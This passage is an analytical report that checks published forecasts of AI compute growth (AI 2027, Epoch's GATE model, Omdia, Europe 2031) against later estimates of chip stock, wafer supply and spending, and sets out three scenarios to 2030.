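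Forecasts differ more about the distant future. GATE caps hardware efficiency at 100,000 times its starting value, and growth slows as efficiency nears the cap. A tenfold improvement covers a fifth of the distance to the cap on a logarithmic scale, so it lowers the growth rate by a fifth, from 27.5% to 22%. By 2030, efficiency would be only about four times its 2025 level, and the growth rate would be about 12% lower than it would be without the cap.

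### Spending and production: mostly too low

Cotra forecast the cost of the largest single training run, assuming $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every two years (1.41× a year) until the cost reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 1.92× a year, so Cotra's growth rate for spending looks too slow, though the comparison is indirect because a supercomputer isn't a training run.

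Omdia, a market research firm, made a clearer mistake. In 2025 it forecast that sales of AI data-centre chips would rise from $207 billion that year to $286 billion in 2030, or about 7% a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. That includes networking equipment, but three such quarters would exceed Omdia's figure for all of 2030. S&P Global (2026) now expects revenue from AI infrastructure for training and inference to rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, or about 31% a year. The largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending much faster than that in 2026.

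Dean's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives figures for each year. He published it in April 2025.

| | AI 2027 forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100-equivalents | about 7 million |
| Compute added in 2025 | 11 million | 13–14.5 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Growth in AI silicon, 2024 to 2025 | 1.64× | about 2.2× |
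| Growth in total 3 and 5 nm output | about 1.15× a year | 1.53× in 2025 |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 33 million by mid-2026 |

The end-of-2025 stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also reports that the stock tripled that year. The mid-2026 figure is the stock of a year earlier multiplied by 2.6, the measured annual growth in peak compute. At the recent pace of sales, the world probably passed Dean's 40 million by the autumn.

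Dean's totals were close partly because he overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and these errors offset each other. Epoch AI considers most of its sales estimates accurate to within about 1.5× either way, so the gap between 18 and 20 million is within the margin of error. His forecast for silicon was further off, as factories and chip designers supplied AI with far more of it in 2025 than he expected.

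He also misjudged when wafers would run short. He thought they were "very unlikely" to limit AI chips through 2027, because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 3 and 5 nm output in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. That combined forecast may still prove right, but nearly all of the newest AI chips need 3 nm wafers, and 3 nm capacity was already short in 2026.

Other forecasts are harder to score. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training by 2030, with a range from 20 to 400 million, and named packaging and HBM as the limits on chip production at the time. The 3 nm shortage has since become another limit, and the total can't be checked yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 46% odds that the world would massively scale up chips and power by 2043, given the earlier steps in their argument.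 They thought the scale-up would be easy if advanced AI needed about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. For comparison, four chip designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025.

GATE has no fixed rate for spending. The model works out how much a society that plans ahead would invest, and makes fast expansion expensive. If new compute in a year equals a share *g* of the existing stock, its cost is the normal price multiplied by

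((1 + a*g*)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × *g*)

where a and χ set how steeply costs rise. Epoch considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 2.5, picked here for illustration, adding 50% to the stock costs 1.4 times the normal price, and adding 150% costs 2.4 times.

The record partly supports this. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the stock of AI compute more than tripled, yet computation per dollar improved 1.62×, so any added cost from expanding that quickly was smaller than the gain from Blackwell. The added cost became visible in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI.

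### Gains that happen once

A growth rate can mislead a forecaster when part of it comes from a gain that can't continue indefinitely. The summary chart for AI 2027 seems to split the growth in wafers for AI into 1.1× a year from more production and 1.5× a year from AI's growing share of it, or 1.65× combined. But if AI used 10% of advanced wafers and its share grew 1.5× a year, it would be using all of them in under six years, and growth in wafers for AI would then fall to 1.1× a year.

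Money can shift between uses in the same way. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the stock of computing power in the United States over several decades. They found that falling prices drove almost all of its growth, and that investment rose much more slowly. But spending within that investment moved towards AI. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. This isn't a true share, because Nvidia sells worldwide, but the sixfold rise suggests how much AI compute can grow while total spending on computers hardly grows.

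A developer can also increase its compute by taking some from others. In an Epoch AI example, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% within five.

| Source of growth | Can it continue? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 8 to 4 bits | No | at most 2× in peak speed, less in training |
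| Adding matrix units | No | none, since AI chips already have them |
| 3 nm wafers from phones and PCs | No | about 1.16× after 2027 |
| Larger share of HBM and packaging | No | 1.1–1.15× |
| Larger share of cash flow spent on capex | No | none at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta without new borrowing, savings or shares |
| New factories | Yes | perhaps 1.25–1.5× a year |
| New chip designs and processes | Yes, for now | 1.32–1.36× a year in computation per dollar |
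| Economic growth | Yes | about 1.03× a year |

### Three scenarios to 2030

Each scenario starts at the end of 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including roughly 13.5 million that year. If 2026 sales follow the 2.5× trend, they will total about 34 million and bring the stock to 54 million. From 2027, yearly sales in the table grow at each scenario's rate.

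| Scenario | Growth in yearly sales | Stock, end of 2030 | Stock if 30% of chips retire each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Precision gains end | 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Production grows only with new factories | 1.69× | 640 million | 470 million |
| Spending grows only with the economy | 1.36× | 360 million | 230 million |

**If precision gains end,** the forecast stock doesn't change. H100-equivalents compare all chips at 8 bits, so the 2.5× annual growth includes almost no gain from shorter number formats. Number formats did add about 1.11× a year to the speed of leading supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, but dividing 2.5 by 1.11 would remove a gain that the 2.5× barely includes, and would wrongly lower the forecast to about 1.6 billion. The world would still lose effective compute. If every chip moved from 8 to 4 bits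 and ran twice as fast, the stock in 2030 would do the work of 4.4 billion H100s, a doubling worth about nine months of growth at the current trend.

**Production grows only with new factories.** Dean expected wafer limits to slow production growth to around 1.25× a year after 2027. This scenario starts the slowdown a year earlier because 3 nm capacity is already short. It keeps his 1.35× a year for better chips, for combined growth of 1.69× a year (1.25 × 1.35). If new factories instead raised production by 1.5× a year, close to the growth in 3 and 5 nm output in 2025, the stock would reach 1.1 billion. The 1.35× may be too high, since speed per die rose only 11% from the H100 to the B200.

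**Spending grows only with the economy.** GATE assumes that world output grows about 3% a year. If spending grows at that rate and each dollar buys 1.32× as much compute every year, the compute bought grows 1.36× a year. The stock still grows almost sevenfold in four years, because more than half of the chips in it at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. It would also reach 100 million by the end of 2027, as Dean forecast.

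The last column uses GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year. That rate includes obsolescence as well as breakdowns, so it probably overstates how many chips leave service. In the slowest scenario, retirements remove more than a third of the stock.

If AI capital spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests, and kept growing at the recent 1.9× a year, it would be almost $7 trillion in 2030, or about 5% of world output. The scenarios limited by factories or by the economy are therefore better guides to 2030 than a continuation of the trend, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

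### The case for slower growth

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. Investors facing uncertain returns also prefer to build in steps and check the revenue before they commit more.

At 2.5× a year, compute grows tenfold in about 2.5 years. If companies keep starting projects on that schedule, but each project is ten times larger than the last and takes a year longer, the projects finish 3.5 years apart. Growth then slows to 10^(1/3.5), or about 1.9× a year. Epoch's rule concerns individual developers, so applying it to the whole world gives only a rough estimate. Lengthening lead times alone would lower growth to a slower steady rate, so other limits would have to explain any further fall.

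Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, forecasts a much larger slowdown. In its forecast, annual compute growth falls from 3.4× historically to 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. Compute, measured by the power it draws, rises from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The forecast's starting point was a 2025 AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030.

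If computation per watt improves 1.34× a year over those five years, 370 gigawatts would provide roughly 1.1 billion H100-equivalents, which matches the factory scenario with faster expansion. The supply of EUV machines alone wouldn't limit the total to 370 gigawatts, because by the same forecast about 700 machines could make chips drawing 780–870 gigawatts. The forecast therefore also depends on shortages of HBM and packaging, and on other products continuing to use much of the EUV capacity.

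The main reason to doubt the forecasts is that earlier forecasters underestimated suppliers, as Dean did for 3 and 5 nm output. But some of the growth in AI chips since then has come from idle production lines and wafers that would have gone to other customers, and both are limited. Cloud companies are also running out of their own cash.

### Could AI speed up chip design and production?

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that growth in AI compute could speed up. AI systems could improve chip designs and manufacturing technology, and later, with robots, build more chip factories. Those chips would run more AI researchers, who would improve the chips again. Growth would speed up if each round produced a larger gain than the last.

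The strength of this effect depends on how much extra research improves chips. In GATE, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14. Ten times the spending multiplies the rate by 10^0.14, or 1.38, which lifts growth from 1.32× to 1.46× a year. Epoch reached 0.14 by multiplying two estimates, 0.4 for the return on research labour and 0.35 for how much labour extra money buys. If AI supplied the labour directly, 0.4 would be the better figure. Ten times the research labour would then multiply the rate by 2.5, and efficiency would double every year.

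The 0.4 value comes from the development of the chess program Stockfish, which is weak evidence about chips. Epoch allows the combined figure to range from 0.0625 to 1, so the model can support either side of the argument.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would speed up hardware much, because they think energy efficiency is close to limits set by semiconductor physics. *GATE* estimates the limit for conventional chips at about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100, at 989 trillion operations a second and 700 watts, does about 1.4 × 10¹², so efficiency could still rise by a factor of roughly 200. If it improved 1.34× a year, it would reach the limit in about 18 years. The estimate of the limit is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, but physics probably won't stop progress before 2030.

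OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best evidence so far that AI helps to design chips. OpenAI says the chip took at least nine months less than usual to get from design code to tape-out. At the usual rate of improvement, finishing a chip nine months sooner gives about 1.23× the computation per dollar. The gain happens once, unless AI also shortens the time between later generations or finds better designs.

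Even a large effect would arrive late. Suppose AI systems multiply chip research by ten at the start of 2028, efficiency then doubles every year, and the resulting chips take two years to reach volume production. No chips sold before 2030 would benefit. In the scenario where spending follows the economy, each dollar spent in 2030 would buy about 1.5 times as much compute, and the stock at the end of that year would be about 420 million instead of 360 million. The difference would grow quickly after that.

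In AI 2027, Dean expected AI to automate much of AI research in 2027 but to have only a small effect on hardware. He forecast that automated design would raise the average chip's performance per unit of area that year to 2.4 times the H100's, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. He reasoned that improvements get harder to find and that companies would use their automated researchers mostly on other problems.

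Factories respond even more slowly. GATE puts the time from the start of construction to production at 1.6 to 2.2 years, and a new manufacturing process takes much longer. AI could shorten planning and raise yields in existing plants, but a factory started in mid-2028 would probably not make its first chips until 2030.
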